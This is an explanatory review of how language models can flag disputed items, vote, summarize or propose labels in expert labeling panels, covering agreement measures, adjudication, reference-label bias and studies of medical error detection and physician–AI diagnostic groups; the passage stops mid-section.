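# Language models as facilitators, summarizers and members of expert labeling panels

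## How expert panels produce labels and where a language model can enter

Many AI systems learn from labels, which are judgments that people attach to examples, such as "this scan shows disease" or "this answer is unsafe". When the judgment requires professional knowledge, developers turn to an expert panel, a group of qualified people who all judge the same item to produce one label. Panelists often disagree, and someone then has to decide the label. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work. Whether that helps depends a good deal on why the experts disagreed and how the panel settles disagreements.

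### What developers use the labels for

One use of expert labels is to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety classifiers, which sort text into safe and unsafe, also learn from human labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point out that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field. A few dozen doubtful labels matter in a set that small.

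A newer method works from a rubric, a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula for turning it into a training reward:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the user's prompt, y the model's answer, s the answer's score on criterion cₖ, and wₖ the weight of that criterion. Experts often write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbot answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) used one part of HealthBench for training and kept the hardest part for evaluation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics spreading to law, education and finance.

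The other use is evaluation, which needs a reference label that evaluators treat as correct when they measure accuracy. This label is often produced less rigorously than one might expect. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the published evidence for 36 approved AI products that read eye images. Of the 167 datasets that tested diagnostic accuracy, 17% had labels from a single grader, 26% from two and 25% from three or more. The studies did not report the number of graders for the rest.

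### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements between experts are simple mistakes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, then compared their majority grade with the grade that three retina specialists agreed on. The most common cause of a mismatch, at 36%, was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Image artifacts that look like disease, such as dust on the lens, caused another 20%.

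Experts also disagree because they lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which physicians had marked whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion, and found that they split on 22.5%. In a subset where other physicians had already classified the conversations, the raters split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They split on 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, and on barely more, 13.4%, when medicine has no settled answer. This suggests some disagreements would disappear if raters had the missing facts, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

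Guidelines can be unclear, or raters can read them differently. In the study by Krause and colleagues, some retina specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters as grounds for referral, but the protocol set the limit at one. The specialists resolved the difference through discussion.

Some disagreements are real differences of judgment, which discussion may not remove. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists diverged most on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or attending to cultural background.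 A study of three psychiatrists can't establish how common such disagreement is, but it shows that well-trained people can disagree this way even with the same instructions.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar pattern among lay raters. It examined posts that some raters labeled "hateful" and others "offensive", where each rater had highlighted the words behind their choice. The highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who disagreed on the label as between raters who agreed (0.59 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the raters were using similar evidence but drawing the line between the labels in different places.

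The distinction matters for what follows, because adding raters averages out random slips but leaves a systematic difference where it was.

### Three ways to reach one label

Suppose five clinicians judge whether a chatbot's medical answer contains an error. Three say no and two say yes. Only one of the two noticed a wrong dose, while the other just found the tone too confident. These judgments are first-pass labels, which raters give alone before any discussion or review.

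Independent aggregation combines the first-pass labels without any contact between the raters. The usual rule is majority vote, which here returns "no error". Voting takes little effort, prevents raters from pressuring each other, and preserves the 3–2 split if the individual labels are stored. But it discards the reasons for the labels. One clinician knows something that the other four do not, and a label based on that knowledge counts the same as one based on a vague unease about tone. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises the same objection to majority votes on offensive language, where the people with relevant experience are often a minority of the raters.

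Weighting the votes helps a little. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace most weighted voting methods to one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each rater confuses one label with another, uses those error rates to estimate the true labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. The clinician who saw the dose would win only if the method rated that clinician accurate enough to outweigh three colleagues. The method also assumes that every item has one true label, which the psychiatrists would dispute.

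In deliberation, raters exchange reasons and may then change their labels. In the example, the clinician points to the dose, the others check it, and the vote probably flips. Krause and colleagues measured the effect of discussion among three retina specialists. Working alone, the specialists each caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% only when they discussed the images on which they differed. The grade reached by discussion was also the reference standard, so no other method could score higher. Still, the specialists could point to the lesion or the speck of dust that had misled someone, which is some evidence that they were correcting errors and not just converging.

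Discussion makes experts' labels less independent, so five matching labels after a discussion are no longer five separate pieces of evidence, and the most persuasive person may be wrong. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports that in trial sessions with three sleep technologists, the dominant members and those with the highest perceived expertise swayed the others. For the main study, the researchers hid identities and had the experts respond in writing, one after another. Twelve panels of three labeled 10,349 half-minute segments of sleep recordings and disagreed on 4,543. After three rounds, 37% of those disagreements were unresolved. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) lists training in argument, a collaborative tone and compatible group members among the conditions for a good discussion.

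Adjudication is a further review that settles an item's label when first-pass labels differ. (Medical papers often use the word for group discussion too.) Typically a senior colleague looks at the disputed item and decides. This saves expert time, since nobody re-examines the items on which everyone agreed, and it always produces an answer. If the adjudicator gets the clinicians' comments along with their votes, he or she has a good chance of learning about the wrong dose.

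The weakness of adjudication is that it replaces the panel's judgment with one person's. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected labels on sections of chatbot answers to medical questions and sent disputed sections to medical professionals for adjudication. Two adjudicators saw the same section in 114 cases and contradicted each other in 22 of them. Adjudication also can't correct an error that the whole panel missed. If one clinician had overlooked the dose and the other had accepted the tone, both would have approved the answer and no adjudicator would have seen it.

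Ong and colleagues found voting, discussion and senior arbitration all in use for eye-imaging products, so there is no standard procedure for a model to fit into.

### Six places where a model can enter

The five clinicians leave room for a language model at six points.

1. Finding disputed items. The model reads the answer before or after the clinicians do and flags it for a closer look, ideally at the sentence with the dose. This could catch the answer even if all five had passed it.
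2. Voting. The model acts as a model judge, a language model that labels or grades items by itself, and its label counts as a sixth vote. A "yes" makes it 3–3. What the extra vote is worth depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the clinicians; researchers express this in effective votes, the number of fully independent voters that would carry as much information.
3. Summarizing. The model condenses the clinicians' comments. "Two reviewers had concerns" would be accurate and useless, because it drops the dose.
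4. Running the discussion. The model asks each clinician for reasons, keeps the talk on the item, and makes sure the one who saw the dose gets a hearing. It takes no side.
5. Arguing. The model does take a side. It might make the case that the dose is wrong, or challenge whatever the majority believes.
6. Proposing the final label. The model suggests "contains an error" to a person who decides. This proposed label saves time if it is right, but it can also cause anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first on a judgment made afterwards.

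### How to measure whether the model helped

A panel's accuracy is the share of its labels that match the reference labels. Accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 chatbot answers contain an error, a panel that labels every answer error-free is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore also report recall, the share of real errors that the panel caught, and precision, the share of its "error" labels that were correct.

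Time per item should include every panelist's time. If five clinicians each spend four minutes on an answer and then discuss it together for six minutes, the label takes fifty minutes of expert time. A model that halves the discussion saves fifteen of those minutes.

How often each label occurs can shift even when accuracy hardly changes. After the discussions that Schaekermann and colleagues organized, the share of sleep labeled as REM (the phase with rapid eye movements) changed by between −7.5% and +1.4%, and fell on average. Doctors use that share in diagnosis. A model that nudged every panel slightly toward "no error" would cause the same kind of shift.

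Finally there is agreement between raters. The raw percentage flatters raters who mostly give the same label, since they would often match by luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the standard corrections. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Say two clinicians label 100 answers. Both say "no error" on 85 and "error" on 5, and they split on 10, five in each direction. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "no error" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they had agreed on 45 answers of each kind and split on the same 10, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% both times.

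Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The first-pass raters in Cecil and Freedman, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, agreed in 85% of paired judgments, but alpha was only about 0.15 because nearly all the matches were on "no error". The low alpha is partly a result of this imbalance in the labels, so it makes sense to read alpha together with the percentage agreement.

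### Why agreement is not accuracy

The five clinicians in the earlier example form ten pairs, and four of the pairs agree. If the two who said yes are right but give in to a confident majority during discussion, all ten pairs will agree on the wrong label. As James notes, agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not whether they are measuring the right thing. People with the same training can miss the same things. A project can also inflate agreement by dropping raters who dissent, a practice that *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticizes. The agreement figure is still useful because a low value can expose unclear guidelines, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes.

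Measuring accuracy directly has a different problem, because the reference label usually comes from a panel too. If the five clinicians' majority vote is the reference, the one who spotted the dose counts as mistaken, and so does any model that flags it.

Cecil and Freedman show how large the effect can be. They had GPT-5 search the chatbot answers for errors. Its precision was 2% when the reference consisted only of sections on which all first-pass raters agreed, and 90% when they added medical adjudicators' decisions on the disputed sections. The model's output was the same in both calculations. The higher figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the model's flags helped determine which sections went to adjudication and the adjudicators read its comments. Even so, most of the flags that counted as false alarms under the first reference were errors that the first-pass raters had missed.

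A poor reference can also hide progress. Krause and colleagues found that sharper input images improved their algorithm's detection of mild or worse disease by less than 1% when measured against majority-vote grades. Measured against grades reached through discussion, its score rose from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Researchers have three partial solutions. They can take the reference from a separate, more qualified panel, as Krause and colleagues did when they tested ophthalmologists against retina specialists. They can plant an error themselves, such as a wrong dose, so that they know it is there, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Or they can look for outside evidence such as a biopsy, but people have to read biopsies too, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached only 75% concordance on breast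 tissue. It is hard to see what could serve as an outside reference for the psychiatrists' dispute over how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user.

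## Using a model to find the items experts should examine

When only one or two people have read each item, or when a whole panel has overlooked the same thing, there is no split vote to reveal a mistake. A model can read every item at little cost, so researchers have tried using one to choose which items experts should re-examine.

### The procedure

Raters first label the items alone, and a model then labels the same items. If the raters disagree with each other or with the model, an expert reviews the item. Otherwise, the label stands. The model's label doesn't count as a vote. If the model flags a correct label, an expert spends a few minutes checking it, and if it flags a real error, the expert can fix it.

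Projects usually hide the model's answer from annotators during the first pass. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgments, and an expert then re-examined the conflicts. The model had found some examples that the annotators overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

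Projects also have to decide how strongly models must disagree with a label before an expert reviews it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models relabel samples from four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. When the models' combined confidence in a contrary label passed 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Disagreements at lower confidence were less reliable signs of an error. A high threshold therefore saves expert time but misses errors about which the models were unsure.

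### What GPT-5 added to a review of medical answers

Cecil and Freedman ran the procedure on 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had instructed the chatbot to put a factual error in 140 of the answers. They divided the answers into sections and gave most of the sections to two or more first-pass raters. In 1,741 of these sections, all the raters saw a factual claim. They disagreed about whether the claim was wrong in 402 sections and agreed in the other 1,339 (alpha was about 0.15). They unanimously chose the label "error" for only six sections.

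GPT-5 then checked the sections as a model judge. Although its prompt described errors as fairly rare and instructed it to report one only when very confident, its flags nearly doubled the number of sections for review.

| Why the section went to review | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass raters disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had instructions to insert an error, but neither raters nor GPT-5 reported one | 35 |
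| Raters reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Two groups adjudicated all 834 sections: 21 general practitioners, who answered from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for published sources. The practitioners found an error in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). GPT-5 had flagged 592 sections. The practitioners confirmed about 90% of those flags and the fact-checkers about 87%.

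The first-pass raters had missed most of these errors. Cecil and Freedman paired each first-pass label in the pool with a medical adjudicator's label for the same section. In 70% of the pairs, the rater had passed the section and the adjudicator found an error. The reverse happened in under 3%. With fact-checkers in place of medical adjudicators, the figures were 64% and 5%. A single first-pass rater caught about 21% of the errors in the reference that included the medical adjudicators' decisions. Medical professionals caught 12%, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. This may be because the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer and the professionals did not, but the groups also labeled different sections.

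In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical adjudicators said that the section contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Other errors were arguably outside the raters' job. Under the first-pass guidelines, raters did not have to verify references, but the adjudicators' instructions gave a nonexistent publication as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that medical adjudicators judged wrong had drawn comments about citations, so it is somewhat unfair to judge the raters by the 21%.

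GPT-5 also missed errors. It passed about 173 sections in which medical adjudicators found an error (71% recall) and 115 in which fact-checkers found one (80% recall). At least one human rater had reported a problem in most of the sections that GPT-5 passed, so a project that replaced its raters with GPT-5 would have missed those errors.

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing dataset in which specialists had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 reported an error in 65 sections where the specialists had marked none, and medical adjudicators confirmed the error in 51 of them (78%). The adjudicators also reviewed 59 sections where only the specialists had marked an error, and confirmed it in 32. The specialists had been looking mainly for clinical harm, so some of GPT-5's additions are trivial, such as a claim about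 the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, though a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure is less trivial.

### What the adjudicators saw, and when

These confirmation rates depend partly on how the researchers asked the question. A medical adjudicator first read the section without comments and chose among "serious error", "minor error", "no error" and "needs more research". The adjudicator then read the earlier reviewers' comments without being told which came from people and which from GPT-5. The researchers then asked adjudicators who had answered "no error" or "needs more research" how they would judge the section *assuming the comments were correct*.

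On the first question, 65% of the judgments were "error". After the adjudicators read the comments, 85% were. Nearly all the adjudicators who had wanted more research now reported an error, and so did about a third of those who had seen no error. In one case, a chatbot had listed ulcerative colitis among the causes of greasy stools. The adjudicator saw nothing wrong at first, but agreed with GPT-5's comment that the disease typically doesn't cause them, and rated the error as serious.

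That looks like a real correction, and such corrections are the reason for showing comments. But adjudicators had to assume the comments were true when answering the second question, and only those who had not yet reported an error received it. Adjudicators could revise an earlier answer, but nothing in the procedure prompted them to reconsider an error they had reported. It seems safest to treat 65% as the share of errors that the medical adjudicators recognized for themselves, and the other 20 percentage points as a mixture of useful information and influence.

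The fact-checkers also judged the section before reading the comments. They searched for evidence only after reading them, so the comments could influence the search. They initially asked for more research in 35% of cases, and their share of "error" judgments rose from 47% to 75%.

Adjudicators of the same kind often disagreed. The medical adjudicators contradicted each other in 22 of 114 shared sections, for an alpha of about 0.05. The fact-checkers contradicted each other in 66 of 203 sections, or 33%, for an alpha of about 0.15. Unbalanced labels lower both alphas, as they did for the first-pass raters, though here the common label was "error". The two groups agreed with each other on 73% of sections, or 0.18 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. GPT-5's agreement with the fact-checkers was 0.40 on the same scale. Cecil and Freedman suggest that GPT-5's judgments resemble a check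 against published sources, while doctors also use clinical experience.

In one dispute, for example, a first-pass rater objected to a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. The fact-checker found no source for the claim and called it a fabrication, but the medical adjudicator thought it was correct.

### Why scores from such a pool favor its contributors

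Researchers who evaluate search engines have long built reference labels this way. In their method, called pooling, people judge only the results that at least one competing system returned. Pooling saves a great deal of work, but it biases the scores in favor of the systems that contributed to the pool. An adjudicator reviews those systems' reports and can add them to the reference, whereas a new system's report on an unreviewed section counts as a false alarm even if it is right.

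Cecil and Freedman measured the effect by running GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt. Against the reference with medical adjudication, its precision fell from 90% to a median of 82%, and its recall from 71% to 67%. Against the fact-checkers' version, precision fell from 90% to 81% and recall from 80% to 74%. The model was the same, but its new flags hadn't gone through review. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83% precision and 59% recall on the medical version, but this doesn't show that it detects fewer errors than GPT-5, because GPT-5 had helped to build the reference. For a fair comparison, adjudicators would have to review a new model's flags before any scores were computed.

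Recall has a further problem, which affects contributors as well: it leaves out every error that nobody reported.

### Errors that nobody flags

The main weakness of this approach is that an error never reaches an expert if the raters and the model all accept it. Ordinary adjudication likewise misses errors that all the raters accept.

If two raters each catch 21% of errors and a model catches 71%, as in the medical study, and their misses are independent, then roughly 18% of errors (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.29) would escape all three. The true share is probably higher, because subtle errors are hard for everyone, so misses tend to coincide, and because the 21% and 71% leave out errors that nobody found. The 35 sections with undetected planted errors are direct evidence that such errors exist, although the chatbot may not have inserted an error every time it was told to. Those sections reached review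 only because the researchers knew where to look.

A project with professional lexicographers had the same blind spot. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a standard test in which a system must pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on 4,917 items and flagged the 363 on which at least six variants' answers differed from the existing label. Three lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items independently. The interface didn't identify the old label or any model's choice, but it highlighted senses that an earlier annotation or a model had marked as plausible. A sense became the label only if at least two of the lexicographers chose it.

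Expert review changed 211 labels, kept 96 and dropped 56 items that had no good answer or no majority, so most of the items the experts examined were changed or dropped. All three lexicographers chose the same sense on only 35.5% of the flagged items, but this rose to 63.1% when the researchers merged closely related senses. Some of the conflicts therefore came from categories too fine for experts to apply consistently, which more review would not fix.

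The other 4,554 items kept their old labels without review, and Philippov and colleagues avoid estimating an error rate for the whole test. They also note that experts reviewed only items where models disagreed with the existing label, so every correction moved a label toward at least one model's answer. The corrected test may therefore somewhat overstate how well models perform.

Other projects have been more willing to accept errors that models and annotators share. Nahum and colleagues treated the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so any mistake the models shared with the label was counted as a correct answer. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined 31 conflicts between GPT-4o and human annotators and found the annotators wrong in 13. It acknowledges that annotators may also have erred where the model agreed with them, but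 speculates that such cases are very rare. The planted medical errors give reason to doubt this, at least for long texts where errors are easy to overlook.

The remedy is for experts to also review a random sample of the unflagged items, which Philippov and colleagues name as a natural extension of their work. If experts checked 200 of the 4,554 unflagged items and found four wrong labels, they would estimate an error rate of 2%, or roughly 90 errors among the 4,554. They would find only a few of those errors in the sample, but they could use the estimate to decide whether the rest are worth looking for.

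### Choosing cases by disagreement between models

A project can also look for difficult items before any expert labels them, by giving the same items to several models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to improve a codebook, the document that defines each label and the rules for applying it. Two education experts had spent six months developing the codebook for transcripts of mathematics tutoring. It had 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, such as giving a hint or praising effort, and the researchers added a "none" label.

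The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance u as

D(u) = −Σ p꜀ log₂ p꜀ / log₂ n

where p꜀ is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six agree, 1 if all six differ and about 0.39 if they split three against three.

For each of 12 target labels, the researchers picked ten utterances to which at least one model had given that label. They favored utterances that brought in new competing labels and used D(u) to break ties. Each expert then labeled 60 utterances and wrote a reason for every choice. The experts saw the utterances in random order, without the models' answers or the target label for which each utterance had been picked. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook using the experts' labels and reasons.

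To test the result, the six models applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 other utterances on which the experts had already agreed.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | – |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts (better version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to a model's questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
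| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | six months of weekly work |

The improvement was greatest for the ten labels on which the models had disagreed most. For these, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 with the experts' final version. Editing a model's draft was quick but achieved almost nothing, probably because the model had no information, when it wrote the draft, about which side of a boundary the experts would put a case on.

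The comparison of three hours with six months needs care because the same two experts did both, and they already knew the material thoroughly from the six months of work. They also did the labeling task after the other two. Accuracy here means how well models reproduce these experts' decisions, so the result is about instructions for models, and human raters might still do better with the experts' own codebook. No group of experts labeled randomly chosen utterances, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing cases by disagreement. It does give good evidence that labeling cases with reasons is a better use of expert time than editing drafts.

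Items that models disagree on do seem to be harder to label. In a separate check by He and colleagues on 825 utterances, the majority label from three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a related pattern with 13 models. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that the other coders disagreed on. But when models all agree, that is only weak evidence that an item is easy, since models with similar training data can make the same mistakes, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes.

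### Asking a model to predict disagreement

An even simpler method would be to ask one model how likely people are to disagree about each item, and send the most contentious items to a panel. Training models to reason at length toward verifiable answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, is a common way to make them more capable, but it appears to make them worse at predicting disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with ordinary chat models that shared the same base. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

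Each model estimated what share of human raters would say yes to a question such as whether a post is hateful. If two of five raters said yes and the model predicted 0.1, its error was 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. The researchers separately analyzed items where at least two raters had dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half. On these items, the reasoning-trained model came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Making reasoning-trained models think for longer rarely helped, but asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually did.

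The difference may come from what the models focus on. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning-trained model and its ordinary counterpart diverged. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of people with different backgrounds. Xu and Jurgens's survey of this research similarly reports that long reasoning mainly determines the final answer and does little to match the spread of human labels.

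These results come from DeepSeek-R1 models and their counterparts, tested on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, mostly labeled by lay people. Newer models may do better, and experts may disagree in more predictable ways than lay people. For now, comparing labels that people and models have given separately looks safer than asking one model to predict where people will disagree. Small models trained directly on human labels beat the best large model on four of the five sets of strongly disputed items, but training them required thousands of items that several people had already labeled.

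## Counting the model as one voter among the experts

In the projects described so far, a model's label could be used to send an item to an expert, but not to decide the item's final label. A panel can also count the model's label as a vote. Unlike a discussion, a vote doesn't let members explain their answers, but the experts' labels stay independent because the experts never see the model's label. How much the extra vote helps depends on the model's accuracy and whether it makes mistakes on the same items as the experts.

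### What an extra vote is worth

Suppose three experts each label 80% of items correctly and their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are correct on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and exactly two are correct on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority label is correct on 89.6%.

A developer now adds two models that are each right on 85% of items. If all five voters err independently, the majority label is right 95.7% of the time. Both models are right on 72.25% of items, where the majority needs only one correct expert and has one 99.2% of the time. On 25.5% of items, one model is right and the other is wrong, so the experts' majority decides and is right its usual 89.6% of the time. Both models are wrong on the remaining 2.25%, where the label is right only if all three experts are, which happens 51.2% of the time.

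If the two models always answer alike, their votes never cancel each other out. They are both right on 85% of items and both wrong on 15%, so the panel's accuracy is 0.85 × 0.992 + 0.15 × 0.512, or 92.0%.

| Panel | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 89.6% |
| Three experts and two independent models | 95.7% |
| Three experts and two models that always answer alike | 92.0% |
| Five experts | 94.2% |
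| Three experts and a voter that copies one of them | 84.8% |

Two more experts would help more than two identical models, even though each expert is less accurate than the models. The last row, which assumes that a coin flip settles ties, shows that adding a voter who copies one expert can make the result worse, because the copy adds no new information and gives that expert a double vote.

### Weighting the votes

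Two models that always agree have the same effect as one model with two votes, so the 92.0% also applies to a panel that counts one model's vote twice. With a single 85%-accurate model that has one vote, the four voters sometimes split 2–2. The panel is right on 90.8% of items if a coin flip settles those ties and on 92.0% if the model's side wins them.

When voters are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. An expert with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 1.39 and a model with 85% accuracy gets 1.73, so the model can break ties but can't outvote two experts who agree.

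Weighting the votes matters more as the model improves. If a model that is right on 95% of items joins the same three experts and all votes count equally, the panel is right on only 93.2%, less than the model alone. With the best weights, the experts can overrule the model only when they are unanimous, and accuracy rises to 96.8%. If the model is right on 99% of items, the best weights give it more weight than all three experts combined, so their votes no longer change any label.

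To set such weights, a project must measure each voter's accuracy on items with reference labels. The formula also assumes that voters' errors are independent, so it gives two models too much combined influence if they often make the same mistakes.

### Physicians and five models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted vote on medical diagnoses. They used 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practice on cases, and 40,762 responses from 3,669 physicians. About 59% of the physicians were residents (doctors still in training). Each response was one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked for the five most probable diagnoses in order.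 They then simulated groups by combining these separate answers, so no physician saw a model's answer. Each case's author supplied the reference diagnosis, and an editorial board checked it before anyone responded.

The researchers first had to identify which answers meant the same thing, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as votes for one diagnosis. They used SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under a single code. Software standardized the spelling, plurals and acronyms in each answer, then looked for an entry with exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the software converted each diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and chose the vocabulary entry with the most similar list. When the researchers tested this second method on diagnoses already matched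 by wording, it gave the same code 99.4% of the time, but it may be less reliable on the unusual phrasings that the first method couldn't match.

Each diagnosis in position r on a voter's list then earned 1/r points, multiplied by that voter's weight. Suppose one physician lists pneumonia and then histoplasmosis (a fungal lung infection), another lists bronchitis and then histoplasmosis, and a model lists histoplasmosis and then pneumonia. With equal weights, histoplasmosis wins with ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 points, although neither physician put it first. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points and bronchitis gets 1.

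The weights came from a fifth of the cases, and the researchers measured accuracy on the other four fifths. Every voter starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, a voter's weight grows by

s × (n − S) / n

where s is the voter's score on the case, n the number of voters and S the sum of all their scores. If a score is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then in a group of five a voter who alone is right gains 0.8. If four are right, each gains 0.2, and if all five are right, nobody gains anything. The rule therefore rewards voters for being right when others are wrong. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. Weighting usually improved accuracy, though mixed groups generally beat single physicians and single models with equal weights too.

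### How accurate the groups were

The table shows how often each voter or group listed the correct diagnosis in its top five. The figure for all five models comes from the preprint *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024).

| Voter or group | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| One physician | 51% |
| Five physicians | 78% |
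| Weakest model | 46% |
| Strongest model | 66% |
| All five models | 72% |

Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or models alone. One physician and one model together did better than either alone, and replacing one physician in a group with the best or second-best model also raised accuracy. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

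The percentages that Zöller and colleagues report also imply an upper limit on the gain, because a vote can't add a diagnosis that no member listed. The strongest model missed the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and a single physician listed it in roughly 30% of those, so a list combining the two could include it in at most about 76% of cases. For five physicians and the strongest model, the same calculation gives a limit of about 85%.

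A labeling project usually needs one answer, not five, so the accuracy of the first-ranked diagnosis is the more relevant measure. Adding more models did little to improve it. In the preprint, Claude 3 Opus ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48.7% of cases, and all five models together did so in 48.2%. But adding even one physician improved on the accuracy of every model.

### Why the physicians helped

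Across the five models, individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, and usually ranked it first. Groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. When a group of five missed the diagnosis, a model listed it in 17% to 32% of cases.

When a physician and a model were both wrong, they tended to give different wrong diagnoses. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially on cases that both voters in a pair got wrong. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, while correct answers all name the same one.

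That advantage probably won't fully carry over to labeling. If the only labels are "error" and "no error", two voters who are wrong about an item choose the same wrong label, even if their reasons are unrelated. A panel choosing between two labels therefore needs voters who make mistakes on different items.

Zöller and colleagues also caution that the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases and left out very rare and very routine ones, and they regard the measured gain as an upper bound on the gain in clinical practice. The age of the models is a more important limit, since all five date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than those available in late 2026.

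### Do people still add accuracy to stronger models?

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, and the remaining ones may be too hard for them as well. Two 2026 experiments with lay raters measured how many correctable mistakes were left.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, science and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Using the confidence of both sides to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

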